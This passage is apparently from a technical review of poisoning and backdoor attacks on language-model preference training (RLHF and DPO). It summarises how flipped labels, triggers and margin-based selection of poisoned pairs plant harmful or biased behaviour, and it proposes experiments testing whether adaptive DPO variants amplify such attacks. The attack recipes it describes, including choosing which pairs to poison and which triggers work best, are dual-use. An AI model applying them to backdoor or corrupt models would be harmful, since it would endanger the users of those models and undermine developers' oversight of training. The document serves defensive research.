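Sanderson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on newer models, Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, with an ordinary sentence as the trigger. Flipping 5% of the reward model's labels had almost no effect by itself. The attack worked only when they also poisoned the earlier round of training on example answers. Rando and Tramèr had poisoned that round too, for simplicity, but they say their attack also works without this step. The newer result conflicts with that claim and suggests that poisoning the reward model is a harder way to attack than the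 5% figure implies.

In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning worked in the attacker's favour. The attack used no trigger and planted favourable or hostile mentions of a name. They injected poisoned pairs amounting to 1% of one data set and 4.6% of another. The resulting reward models scored an answer with the planted mention above the original best answer in 80% to 95% of comparisons. They then trained the language model with best-of-N, a simple method in which the model writes N answers to each prompt (here 32) and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. They ran this loop three times. In 18 of 24 attacks, the planted mentions became more common from round to round and ended up in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attacks that planted praise, the final model praised the target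 in response to nearly every prompt.

This is a kind of amplification, but it comes from repeated selection, not from extra weight on hard pairs. The loop can select planted answers only if the model already produces some. Attacks always succeeded when the language model produced the planted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned model's answers, it rarely selected the planted ones unless they had become the majority.

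### Choosing which labels to flip under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so the poisoned pairs train the language model directly. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested how much it matters which pairs are poisoned. They trained three open models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) on 42,537 pairs from the same harmlessness data. To poison a pair, they added a trigger to its prompt and swapped its labels, as in the earlier attack.

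In one version, they picked the pairs to poison at random. In the other, they first trained a model by DPO on the clean data, computed its margin on every pair, and poisoned the pairs with the largest margins. A clean model gives the original labels on these pairs the highest probability, so reversing them produces the labels it would rate least likely.

To measure the damage, Pathmanathan and colleagues gave each trained model 200 test prompts with and without the trigger. A reward model trained on clean data scored the answers. The poison score is the drop in score caused by the trigger, so a value near zero means the trigger had little or no effect on the score.

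| Pairs poisoned | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, selected | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.08 | – | – |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

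*Poison scores after five passes through the data, from Pathmanathan and colleagues. Higher means more harmful answers when the trigger is present.*

At 0.1% of the data, or about 43 pairs, neither random nor selected poisoning had much effect. At 0.5%, random poisoning had no visible effect, while the selected pairs clearly changed all three models. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning a well-chosen 0.5% of the data has the same effect as poisoning 4% to 5% at random. That holds for Llama 2 when GPT-4 rates the answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, where the selected 0.5% scored 3.42 and the random 5% scored 2.93. The poison scores support a smaller advantage. On every model, the selected 0.5% did less damage than a random 4%. The selected 1% roughly matched a random 4% on Llama 2 and Gemma and beat it on Mistral, so careful selection reduced the amount of poison needed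 by about three quarters.

At low poisoning rates, the number of training passes also matters. With 0.5% selected poison, Llama 2's score was 0.78 after two passes and 2.46 after five. With 4%, it was 5.42 after two. A rule that makes the model learn poisoned pairs faster would therefore matter most when there are few such pairs and training is short. The stronger attacks at low β, mentioned earlier, were on Llama 2 at poisoning rates of 4% and 5%.

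Selection by margin has a practical weakness: the best pairs to poison differ from model to model. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train has to guess, and selecting pairs with the wrong model may work little better than choosing at random. How surprising a pair is also depends on the model, so a data set has no fixed list of surprising pairs.

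Without a trigger, the attack was far weaker. On Mistral, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip a selected 25% of the labels to match the effect of flipping a random 50%, and even randomly chosen pairs with a trigger worked better than selected pairs without one. An attacker is unlikely to control a quarter of a large data set. The difference also matters for adaptive methods, because flips without a trigger are most likely to stay surprising throughout training. Attacks with a trigger are easier to carry out, but their pairs can stop being surprising.

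### Does surprise explain the damage?

The reward-model experiments are evidence against the idea that the selected poison is so effective because DPO gives surprising pairs extra weight. A reward model trains on the same logistic loss as DPO, so it also gives these pairs more weight. Yet when Rando and Tramèr poisoned the pairs with the widest reward gap according to a clean reward model, the results were mixed. At 0.5% poisoning, the selected pairs did less damage than random ones, lowering accuracy on triggered pairs to 49.1% compared with 42.5%. At 3% they did more damage, lowering it to 29.0% compared with 38.2%. At 5% both attacks lowered accuracy to about 28%, close to the floor of 27%, which left little room for selection to do more damage.

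There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. Yang and colleagues show that in a simplified version of DPO, flipping a label changes the total gradient by an amount that does not depend on the model's current state. Before the flip, the bleach pair pulls in the right direction with a weight of 0.12, and afterwards it pulls in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.88, a total change of 1. An ambiguous pair goes from 0.5 in the right direction to 0.5 in the wrong one, which is also a total change of 1. The flipped bleach pair pulls harder, but flipping the ambiguous pair removes more helpful pull (0.5 against 0.12), so comparing only the weights after the flip overstates the bleach pair's advantage to the attacker.

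High-margin pairs probably also differ from random pairs in their content. Many pairs in the harmlessness data contain no harmful answer. In one example printed by Sanderson and colleagues, the prompt asks how to ambush a politician. One answer is a confused "I have no idea" and the other remarks that this is a very serious question. A model trained with those two labels swapped would learn almost nothing about complying with harmful requests. A random sample will include many such pairs, whereas pairs with large margins are more likely to set a clear refusal against a clearly harmful answer. If this explanation is right, the selected pairs work better because of their content, and they would do so even if DPO gave every pair the same weight.

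*DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that take images as well as text, and it writes each DPO update as a weight multiplied by a direction. The attack ranks candidate pairs only by direction, using how well each pair's gradient aligns with the change the attacker wants. *DPOison-VL* notes that the weights start to differ between pairs only as training proceeds. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried a cruder ranking by gradient direction, based on alignment with the average gradient of the clean data. This worked better than choosing pairs at random but worse than ranking by margin. Using it to narrow down a set of high-margin pairs mostly weakened the attack at low poisoning rates. At 1% on Mistral, the poison score fell from 4.57 to 2.82.

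The content account does not yet explain why selecting pairs by reward gap strengthened the attack so little against the full reward-model pipeline. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-step learning makes it robust to efficient attacks. This is a guess, but it is plausible because DPO trains the language model directly on the selected harmful answers, while PPO's second step uses only scores for answers the model generated itself. If a shortage of triggered prompts limits the attack on PPO, as Rando and Tramèr's explanation implies, then the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their quality, and selection doesn't change the number. Consistent with this, Pathmanathan and colleagues found PPO and DPO about equally vulnerable to random poisoning.

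None of these experiments varied the weight of a pair while holding its text fixed. A direct test would be to poison the same high-margin pairs under DPO and under a loss that weights all pairs equally. If the attack were just as strong with equal weights, the extra weight would not be the cause of its strength, and there would be less reason to worry about methods that increase that weight.

### Attacks built from ambiguous pairs

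Some attackers deliberately avoid surprising pairs. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to write longer answers, which take more computation to produce, without becoming noticeably less safe. They considered only pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer. They kept the pairs with the smallest reward gap, then flipped the labels on those with the largest difference in length, which made up 5% of the data. They chose small gaps because flipping the preference between two equally safe answers does little damage to safety training, and such damage might reveal the attack.

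With the selected pairs flipped, the model trained by PPO wrote a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of prompts. Flipping random pairs from the same pool of candidates gave 57%. As a side effect, the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% with no poison to 9.9% after the selected flips and to 13.7% after random flips. When Wang and colleagues poisoned only questions containing the word "How", the model wrote longer answers to 70% of those questions and to 54% of others.

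Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) made a similar choice in *PoisonBench*, a large benchmark. They wanted to degrade one quality of a model's answers, such as truthfulness, when a trigger is present. They preferred to flip pairs whose two answers were similar in overall quality, because such flips are harder to notice.

A rule that gives extra weight to surprising pairs would have little effect on the flipped pairs in these attacks, and so would a defence that discounts surprising pairs. A rule that gives extra weight to all pairs with margins near zero would strengthen the attacks. The labels were also never meant to reflect length, so the clean pairs do little to contradict the attacker, and flips with small margins can systematically shift the model's preference about length without standing out.

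### Dose, trigger and model

*PoisonBench* covers the widest range of models. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of a preference data set so that a short question at the end of the prompt would make a model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Trump, and then trained 22 open models on the data by DPO. Averaged over four names, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than 1 point in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14B model and 54 for the 32B. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was slightly more resistant.

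Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For mentions of Tesla by Llama 3 8B, it is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where *f* is the frequency of the name and *r* the poisoning rate, both as fractions. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4. The curve gives 0.06% without poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues take the relationship as a sign that even very small amounts of poison can change a model dramatically. For this example, their own formula implies the opposite: the first 1% adds about a fifth of a percentage point, and nearly all of the damage comes between 3% and 5%. The formula shouldn't be stretched far, though. For mentions of Trump by the same model the fit is looser, and at 3% it predicts a frequency of more than 100%.

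With a curve this steep, the effect of an adaptive rule would depend heavily on the starting poisoning rate. If a rule made a 3% poisoning rate act like 4%, the share of answers mentioning Tesla would rise from about 4.5% to 19%. If it made 0.5% act like 0.7%, the change would be too small to notice. These figures only indicate scale, because giving poisoned pairs more gradient weight is not the same as adding more of them.

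The choice of trigger can matter more than the poisoning rate. At the same 3% rate, Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points when the trigger was a conversational question and by 97 points when it was an out-of-place word. Fu and colleagues found that triggers that don't fit their context tend to work best. This may be because a distinctive trigger lets the model treat the poisoned prompts as a separate case, so the clean pairs do little to counteract the poison.

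Sanderson and colleagues found newer models easier to poison through DPO than older results suggest. They poisoned randomly chosen pairs, using an ordinary sentence as the trigger. With 1.5% of the preference data poisoned, Qwen3 1.7B gave harmful, compliant answers to 92.8% of triggered test prompts, and with 2% it did so for all of them. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 4% to 5% for random poisoning to work in 2024-era 7B models. The studies used different models, triggers and measures, so model age may not explain the whole gap.

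Poisoning an earlier training stage further reduced the amount of poisoned preference data needed. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples in the first round of training, about 22 examples, poisoning 1% of the preference data was enough for the attack to succeed completely. When they poisoned only the early examples, DPO on clean data eliminated the effect, even at a poisoning rate of 4%. They describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than removed, because a small amount of poisoned preference data restored it. These results suggest testing adaptive methods at poisoning rates of around 1% or less, because at 2% the attack already succeeds completely against plain DPO and an adaptive method could not do worse.

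*PoisonBench* also includes a small comparison of loss functions, which is the closest this group of experiments comes to a test of weighting. On Llama 2 7B, Fu and colleagues used a separate reward model to measure how far a trigger lowered the helpfulness and harmlessness of the model's answers. The average drop was 30.0 points under DPO, between 27 and 29 under SimPO and SLiC-HF, and 22.7 under IPO. It was 28.6 under rDPO, which corrects for an assumed share of wrong labels.

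IPO's low success rate is the opposite of what gradient weights alone would predict. Its loss is the squared distance between the log-ratio margin *h* and a fixed target, so its weight on a pair keeps growing as the pair becomes more surprising, whereas DPO's weight levels off at 1. Fu and colleagues attribute the result partly to IPO's resistance to overfitting. IPO stops increasing the margin once it reaches the target, and reduces it if it goes beyond. Without the trigger, IPO also moved helpfulness 21 points from the clean model's level, compared with 12 for DPO, so the lower success rate may partly reflect other differences between the runs. In this comparison, which used only one model, the loss that weights surprising pairs more heavily did not produce a stronger attack.

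### Learning a preference without acting on it

A model can learn the attacker's preference and still not behave as the attacker wants. In the DPO runs in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, two models learned nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but 10% poison raised the attack's success rate on new prompts from 1% to only 30% in one model and 7% in the other. The trigger was any prompt about artificial intelligence, for which the chosen answer took a negative view of AI and the rejected answer gave similar information without the negativity. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, the same researchers' attacks succeeded at least 82% of the time in all 30 configurations, at poison rates of 2% to 10%.

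They suggest this happens because DPO trains on a comparison between two answers. Suppose a model starts with a log-probability of −60 for the chosen answer and −50 for the rejected one, and training moves these to −58 and −75. The model now strongly prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one, but it is still very unlikely to write it and will write something other than these two answers instead. This may be less of a problem for backdoors that unlock harmful compliance, since many models can already produce harmful answers and have only been trained to hold back. That would help explain why Sanderson and colleagues got nearly complete success from a much smaller dose. However, each configuration in the BenchDoor experiments ran only once, so the difference between 30% and 7% may be partly due to chance.

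Once a model has learned the poisoned pairs, they no longer look hard. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to clean a data set with 5% poison by removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss under a Mistral model trained on it. This missed most of the poison, however it had been selected. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poison selected by margin but did poorly against poison selected in other ways. The pattern was even clearer in the BenchDoor experiments with supervised fine-tuning, where after two passes a poisoned example had a lower loss than a clean one in at least 97% of comparisons on all three tasks.

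The pairs that would be hardest for a clean model can thus end up among the easiest for the poisoned one. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a backdoor's pairs lose their extra weight once the model has learned the trigger. But a rule that uses margins from a separately trained clean model would keep treating these pairs as hard throughout training.

### Poison sets of equal size can differ widely

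In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) found that the number of poisoned examples can be a poor guide to an attack's strength. They used supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs. In their main tests, they planted three backdoors in Llama 3 8B with two to nine poisoned examples each. For each backdoor, they held the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which examples they poisoned. Success ranged from 3% to 80%.

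Ranking the examples individually did not find the best sets, because the examples interact. In one backdoor, which made the model refuse harmless requests, a set built up step by step had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best individually reached only 49% together, and four copies of the single best one reached 0%. Muhamed and colleagues did better by training a second model to predict the success of whole sets. With the same budget of 1,500 training runs, the best sets from this method averaged 77%, while those from the strongest ranking of individual examples averaged 56%. Some of the advantage carried over to models not used in the search. For two of the three backdoors, the selected sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models, and for the third they did so on four.

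Margin-based selection in DPO also ranks pairs individually, so the attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues is probably not the worst case. But interactions between pairs may be weaker there. A set of 212 pairs depends less on any one pair than a set of four does, and the attack did not improve when Pathmanathan and colleagues spread their selection over more varied topics.

Random variation between training runs adds to the problem. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the amount of clean data, their selected sets failed completely in training that used every example at each step. In the more usual training on small random batches, some runs with the same data reached up to 71%. A comparison between DPO and an adaptive method that used one poison set and one run of each could easily show a gap of 10 or 20 points even if the methods did not differ. Distinguishing amplification from chance would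 require several poison sets and several runs on each.

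## Tests of difficulty-adaptive methods on corrupted data

No published experiment appears to compare how often a planted attack succeeds after difficulty-adaptive training and after ordinary DPO on the same poisoned pairs. The closest evidence is in the papers that introduced the adaptive methods. Some of their experiments used poor-quality or reversed pairs, but they measured general answer quality or training stability. Two other lines of work do involve attackers, one on defending models against malicious instructions in their input and the other on disrupting models that grade their own answers.

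### Per-pair β on data of mixed quality

Wu and colleagues report the result that looks most like amplification. They started with a public set of dialogues in which the two answers in each pair were usually of similar quality. In some pairs, they replaced the rejected answer with one written by a small language model, which left a wide gap in quality. They varied the share of these high-gap pairs in the training data and used GPT-4 to judge how often the trained model's answer beat the one that annotators had chosen.

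When 10% of the pairs were high-gap, ordinary DPO won 50.2% of comparisons, and setting β separately for each pair made little difference (49.2%). At 40%, DPO won 29.2%, the per-pair version won 16.8%, and a version that set one β for each batch won 34.9%. Wu and colleagues attribute the per-pair version's drop to outliers. They found that it spread the margins over a wider range, which made extreme pairs more extreme.

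But these outliers were correctly labelled. The chosen answer in a high-gap pair was still the better one, and by more than before, so the pair should get a strongly positive margin, not the negative one of a flipped pair. The experiment shows that per-pair β performs badly when margins vary widely, which is a different problem from strengthening false labels.

Correct labels could cause this damage because the per-pair formula can make β negative for pairs far below the average margin. Suppose high-gap pairs have a margin of 5, ordinary pairs have a margin of 0.5, and α is 0.6. If 10% of the pairs are high-gap, the average margin is 0.95 and an ordinary pair's β is 73% of its usual value. If 40% are high-gap, the average margin is 2.3 and an ordinary pair's β is slightly negative, so training pushes the model away from the correct label.

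These margins are invented. This also can't be the whole explanation, because DPO with a fixed β dropped sharply too, from 48.0% at a 30% share to 29.2% at a 40% share. But it suggests an attack that needs no false labels. Someone who added many very easy pairs might raise the running average enough to stop the model from learning from the others. Sharing one β across a batch largely removes this weakness, because each batch's average rises along with the running average.

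Per-pair β also did worse when Wu and colleagues added no outliers. In these runs, they trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, and took the margins from an outside reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, per-pair β lowered the win rate from 44.7% to 43.8% with one reward model and from 53.7% to 49.1% with another. Batch-level β raised it to 45.7% and 54.9%. A rule that does worse even on clean data is a poor candidate for a poisoning comparison, since any extra failures could come from the same weakness.

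The batch-level method is partly a defence, because its filter tends to remove pairs with unusual margins. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the filter alone raised the win rate from 51.5% to 53.4%, batch-level β alone raised it to 55.2%, and the two together to 57.1%. A poisoning test of only the full method would not separate the effects of the two parts.

Wu and colleagues also tried removing a fifth of each batch based on gradient size. Dropping the pairs with the largest gradients worked better than dropping those with the smallest or some of both. They suspect that the large-gradient pairs are especially likely to have flipped labels. They did not check the labels, but if they are right, ordinary DPO already updates most strongly on many of the mislabeled pairs in a widely used public data set.

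### Reversed labels and exploding gradients

Rho trained a 7B Qwen model on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, some with reversed labels. It selected enough pairs with a reward-model margin above 7 to make up 30% of the training data, and swapped their labels. It then compared ordinary DPO, MADPO, and MADPO without the cap on the weight of pairs with very negative margins. Rho turned off gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks any update above a set size, so that instability would be visible.

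Without the cap, the gradient's size jumped by orders of magnitude. With the cap, it stayed close to DPO's.

The explosion came from the part of MADPO that weakens the preference taught on easy pairs, not from the part that strengthens it on hard ones. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 10 points higher than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, honest annotators would choose the lower-scored answer about once in 22,000 comparisons. Rho designed MADPO to teach a weaker preference on such pairs, say 5 points, which corresponds to a contrary label about once in 150 comparisons. It does this mainly by multiplying the weight of the rare contrary label by about 150. This works if contrary labels are that rare, but when an attacker reverses a large share of the clear comparisons, every reversed label gets the same multiplier.

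This can amplify poisoned feedback, and anyone designing a similar rule could reproduce the problem by accident. Rho's cap prevents the amplification, but only by returning these pairs to their ordinary DPO weight.

The outcome also depends on which labels the reward model was trained on. Rho writes that the swap moved the selected pairs' margins from above 7 to below −7. That follows only if the reward model's scores stayed the same, so it must have been trained on the original labels. A developer with poisoned data would usually have no such model, and one who did could use it to remove the suspect pairs. A reward model trained on the corrupted data might score many pairs in line with their swapped labels, so the extreme negative margins and the resulting explosion might not appear.

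Rho measured only the size of the gradient, not the quality of the trained model or the success of any attack. Clipping would probably have kept the uncapped version stable, but it scales down the whole update, so the flipped pairs would still have dominated the update's direction. Steady gradients also don't mean that a model resisted the false labels, since ordinary DPO had steady gradients too and does learn from flipped pairs. Rho rightly presents the test as a check on a theorem about gradient size, not as a simulation of realistic errors.

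### Where the gains on ordinary data come from

Rho's results on unaltered data are the best reason to accept some risk of amplification. A language model judged each trained model's summaries against the starting model's. Ordinary DPO had a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 42% to 45%, depending on how much randomness the models used when writing. A version of MADPO with only the rule for low-margin pairs reached 80% to 83%, while a version that only held back easy pairs reached 48% to 52%. Rho concludes that learning aggressively from subtle comparisons matters most in noisy, real-world data.

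However, the rule for low-margin pairs increases their weights only modestly. With its coefficient at 4, the maximum in the stress test, the increase is at most 42%, at an explicit margin of about 0.6. The version Rho calls "Amplification-Only" also keeps the formula's very low weights for pairs whose labels the reward model mildly contradicts. Much of the gain may come from these low weights, in which case the result supports discounting suspect pairs at least as much as emphasising hard ones.

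Another of Rho's tests raised the coefficient's maximum from 2 to 6, and the net win rate rose from 39% to 59%. A higher maximum both strengthens the pairs the reward model agrees with and weakens those it doesn't, so this test does not separate the two effects. These runs kept β at 0.1, and even the best stayed well below 80%, so part of the larger gain probably depends on tuning β or other settings.

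Those low weights could also help an attacker. If the attacker poisons so many pairs on one topic that the reward model predicts the false labels, the remaining honest labels on that topic will contradict the model, and MADPO will cut their weight instead. Rho did not test this case, which may be the most plausible way for MADPO to amplify an attack.

Liu and colleagues compared the two directions of emphasis more explicitly. The version of their loss that emphasised pairs the model ranked wrongly did worse than DPO, while the version that emphasised correctly ranked pairs did better. The better version raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama 3 8B, and from 20.6% to 22.5% for a 7B Mistral model.

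This fits the view that surprising pairs are poor training data, but the comparison was uneven because the first version used a γ of 1 and the second only 0.05. With γ at 1, a model learns almost nothing from easy pairs, which might make it do worse even if every surprising label were correct.

Liu and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both versions, although a loss that shrinks most gradients may need a different one. They added no false labels to their data, which had been labelled by GPT-4 or a reward model. Their result is a reason not to expect much benefit from emphasising surprising pairs, but it does not show how much that emphasis would help an attacker.

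β-DPO and the ε-DPO method of Lee and colleagues treat hard pairs in opposite ways, but both beat DPO, which uses a fixed β. On the same length-corrected test with Llama 3 8B, DPO won 40.3% of comparisons, β-DPO 43.4% and ε-DPO 46.4%. The β-DPO figure comes from that method's own paper, so small differences in set-up may affect the comparison. A developer could not tell from these scores how either method would handle a flipped label.

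Lee and colleagues did not add label noise, but one of their results is relevant to poisoning. They found that the model moved away from the reference model faster when they increased ε, which sets the size of each adjustment to β. This agrees with the earlier calculation in which the shared β drifts downward and loosens the constraint on all pairs, including poisoned ones.

They also print a pair that they consider close to a label flip. The user asks about the singer Bessie Smith's background. The chosen answer only offers links, while the rejected one attempts to tell her life story. After DPO training, the model's margin on this pair was +88, so it had fully fit the doubtful label. Lee and colleagues object that β-DPO would raise β here and enlarge the gradient of a bad pair, but at such a large margin the gradient is already close to zero. The label may not even be wrong, since much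 of the life story in the rejected answer looks invented.

### Extra practice on hard cases with trusted labels

Concentrating on hard examples can also protect a model. In *COPA*, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into the text a model processes. They trained it on nine kinds of attack, one after another. To keep it from forgetting the earlier ones, they stored 60 examples, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and mixed some into later training. They picked an example more often if the model preferred the safe answer only weakly, or preferred the unsafe one.

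With stored examples picked at random and everything else kept the same, attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time. Favouring the hard examples helped the defender, cutting this to 3.5%. This experiment measured attack success directly, unlike the papers on DPO variants.

The attackers in this experiment, however, could only write malicious inputs for the finished model. They could not alter the training data or the stored examples, so examples were hard because of weaknesses in the model, not because of falsified labels.

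Even a false label in the store would probably do limited harm, because the stored answers only affect how often a prompt comes up. Sood and colleagues use GRPO, in which the model writes several new answers to each selected prompt and an automatic judge marks them as safe or unsafe. If an attacker swapped the safe and unsafe answers to a prompt that the model already handles well, the prompt would look hard and come up more often, but the judge would still reward safe answers. The attack would waste some training time without reversing what the model learned. To do more harm, the attacker would have to corrupt the judge.

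In DPO, by contrast, a flipped label reverses the update and can also increase its weight. This is the main reason the COPA result does not apply to poisoned preference pairs. Sood and colleagues tried DPO in place of GRPO, and attacks succeeded 33.5% of the time even though the labels were trustworthy. They think DPO overfitted to the newest attack and overwrote earlier defences, so favouring hard examples does not guarantee a good result even with clean labels.

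### Corrupted labels in a feedback loop

One experiment measured the amplification of false labels during preference training, although the cause was a feedback loop and not a weighting rule. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that supply their own training labels. The model writes several answers to each question, judges them, and trains on these judgments with DPO. The updated model then writes and judges the answers in the next round.

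To see how errors spread, Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the model's correct judgments and used GPT-5 to rate the answers after each round. They compared the normal procedure with one in which a frozen copy of the starting model did all the judging. The first update was the same in both, so any later difference had to come from changes in the judge.

In one setting, the flips lowered the initial agreement between Llama 3.1 8B's judgments and GPT-5's from 84.8% to 72.1%. After the shared first update, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points over the next two rounds under the normal procedure, but by only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. When the flips lowered the initial agreement to 17.0%, quality fell by another 48.8 points under the normal procedure and 6.0 points with the frozen judge. Most of the damage after the first update therefore came from the model's own worsening judgment.

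β-DPO, ε-DPO and FocalPO have a weaker version of this loop. They calculate their weights or β values from the model being trained, so poison learned early can change how strongly later pairs affect training. But the labels stay fixed, which should limit the effect. MADPO avoids the loop altogether because its reward model does not change during DPO.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who edited no labels but favoured training questions on which the model's judgments disagreed most with GPT-5's. This concentrated training on the model's mistakes. A difficulty-adaptive rule could do something similar by accident if false labels tended to look hard. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's answer quality was 74.5% with the attack and 92.2% without it. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6% to 39.9% with the attack and to 45.4% without it, so the attack accounts for only 5.5 points of the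 drop.

The same experiments compare CREAM, a variant of self-rewarding training, with the standard method under attack. CREAM shifts some weight from a preference label to its opposite when successive versions of the model rank the answers differently. It produced better final answers than the standard method in all eight combinations of model and attack. CREAM also did better on the 3B model without an attack (56.4% against 45.4%), so part of its lead is unrelated to the attacks.

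On that model, the attack on question selection lowered CREAM's score by 1.7 points and the standard method's by 5.5, each relative to its own attack-free result. A second attack, which put misleading text in front of each question, lowered CREAM's score by 7.0 points and the standard method's by 13.3. CREAM, which discounted doubtful labels, therefore lost less under both attacks, although differences of a few points could be due to chance. Neither method gave doubtful labels extra weight, so these results don't show whether doing so would make the attacks more damaging.

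### The missing experiment

A direct test could use a small model, since Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor worked under ordinary DPO on Qwen3 1.7B. A researcher could start from their set-up and lower the poisoning rate until the backdoor's success rate under DPO fell to between 20% and 50%, which would leave room for another method to raise or lower it. The researcher would then train with every method on the same poisoned pairs, using the tuning described earlier.

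The choice of methods matters because most adaptive methods change several things at once.

| Training rule | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | The baseline |
| A loss with equal weights for all pairs | Whether DPO's own emphasis on surprising pairs helps the attacker |
| (1−*p*)<sup>γ</sup> and *p*<sup>γ</sup>, at the same small γ | The effect of emphasising wrongly or correctly ranked pairs, without the mismatch in γ |
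| β-DPO with and without its filter | Whether the filter hides a harmful effect of changing β |
| MADPO with a reward model trained on clean data or on the poisoned data | Whether its safety depends on a clean reward model |
| ε-DPO, and DPO with the same average β at each step | Whether any effect comes from treating pairs differently or from loosening the constraint on all of them |

Randomly shuffling an adaptive method's calculated weights among the pairs in each batch would also help identify the cause. This control keeps the size and spread of the weights but breaks their link with difficulty. If the attack succeeded more often with the real weights than with the shuffled ones, the emphasis on hard pairs would be responsible. If both strengthened the attack equally, the likely cause would be a general change in how fast or how far the model learns. The same control works for methods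 that give each pair its own β.

Tests should use at least three kinds of poisoned data. The first, clear-cut pairs with flipped labels and a trigger, would test the main concern. The second would use the same flips without a trigger to show what happens when clean pairs keep contradicting the poisoned ones, though this attack would need a much higher poisoning rate. The third would flip ambiguous pairs, like those in the attack that made answers longer, for comparison. A rule that favours surprising pairs should strengthen the first attack more than the third. If it strengthened both equally, the explanation based on surprise would probably be wrong.

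Measuring attack success several times during training and at the end would show whether an adaptive method only plants a backdoor sooner or also makes it stronger. Recording the poisoned pairs' margins and weights during training would show whether the method ever gave them the extra emphasis that the formulas predict.

Random variation between runs is the main practical difficulty. If the success rate varies between repeated runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a true difference of 10 points between two methods with 80% power takes about 17 runs of each. If the standard deviation is 5 points, about six runs of each are enough. At 17 runs each, testing the ten configurations in the table with three kinds of poison would require 510 runs, not counting the shuffled controls. That is a lot, but Muhamed and colleagues used a budget of 1,500 training runs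 to search for effective poison sets.

In a second round of tests, the attacker could tailor the poison to each method. The attacker might concentrate the poison on one topic against MADPO, so that the reward model learns the poisoned preferences. Against per-pair β, adding very easy pairs might work better than flipping labels.

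## Whether surprising pairs are wrong or informative

Favouring hard pairs makes sense if most of them are correctly labelled and teach the model something new, but it makes the model worse if most are mislabelled, even when nobody has attacked the data. Real preference data sets contain both kinds, and the accidental mislabelling also makes an attacker's poisoned pairs harder to detect.

### Why the hardest pairs do harm

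*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* measured each pair's difficulty using models that had not been trained on it. The researchers split a data set at random into two halves, trained a model by DPO on each half, and computed each model's loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2) with and without the hardest pairs. On UltraFeedback, a public data set rated by a language model, including the hardest half lowered the win rate by 9.4%.

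Some of that loss may be due to answer length. Models trained only on the easier half tend to write longer answers, which automated judges often favour. When Pang and colleagues tested this approach on Llama 3 8B, it won 30.4% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 16.8%. After a correction for length, the win rates were 8.9% and 9.4%. In the original tests, which used a different judge, the approach still had a clear lead after the correction (24.9% against 18.2%).

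To find out whether wrong labels caused the harm from hard pairs, the original researchers reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller data set, Argilla-7K. This did not help, and they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would correct 10% of the data set and corrupt another 30%. The result is evidence against most of the hard labels being wrong, but a large minority could still be. Argilla-7K is also cleaner than UltraFeedback, where hard pairs did more harm.

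Their test of model size is more convincing. Training on the easiest 64% of pairs worked best for a 3B model, while the best share for a 14B model was the easiest 81%. Some pairs that hurt the small model must have been correctly labelled but too difficult for it, because a wrong label does not become correct when the model gets bigger. The hardest 19%, which hurt even the 14B model, could be mislabelled, too difficult, or a mixture.

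The printed examples suggest a mixture of wrong labels and correct labels on hard tasks. Around the point where performance starts to fall, the labels are correct but the tasks involve long sums or translation from Japanese into Filipino. Among the very hardest pairs, some labels look plainly wrong. In one pair, the task is to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer does this, while the chosen one goes on to describe the scenery.

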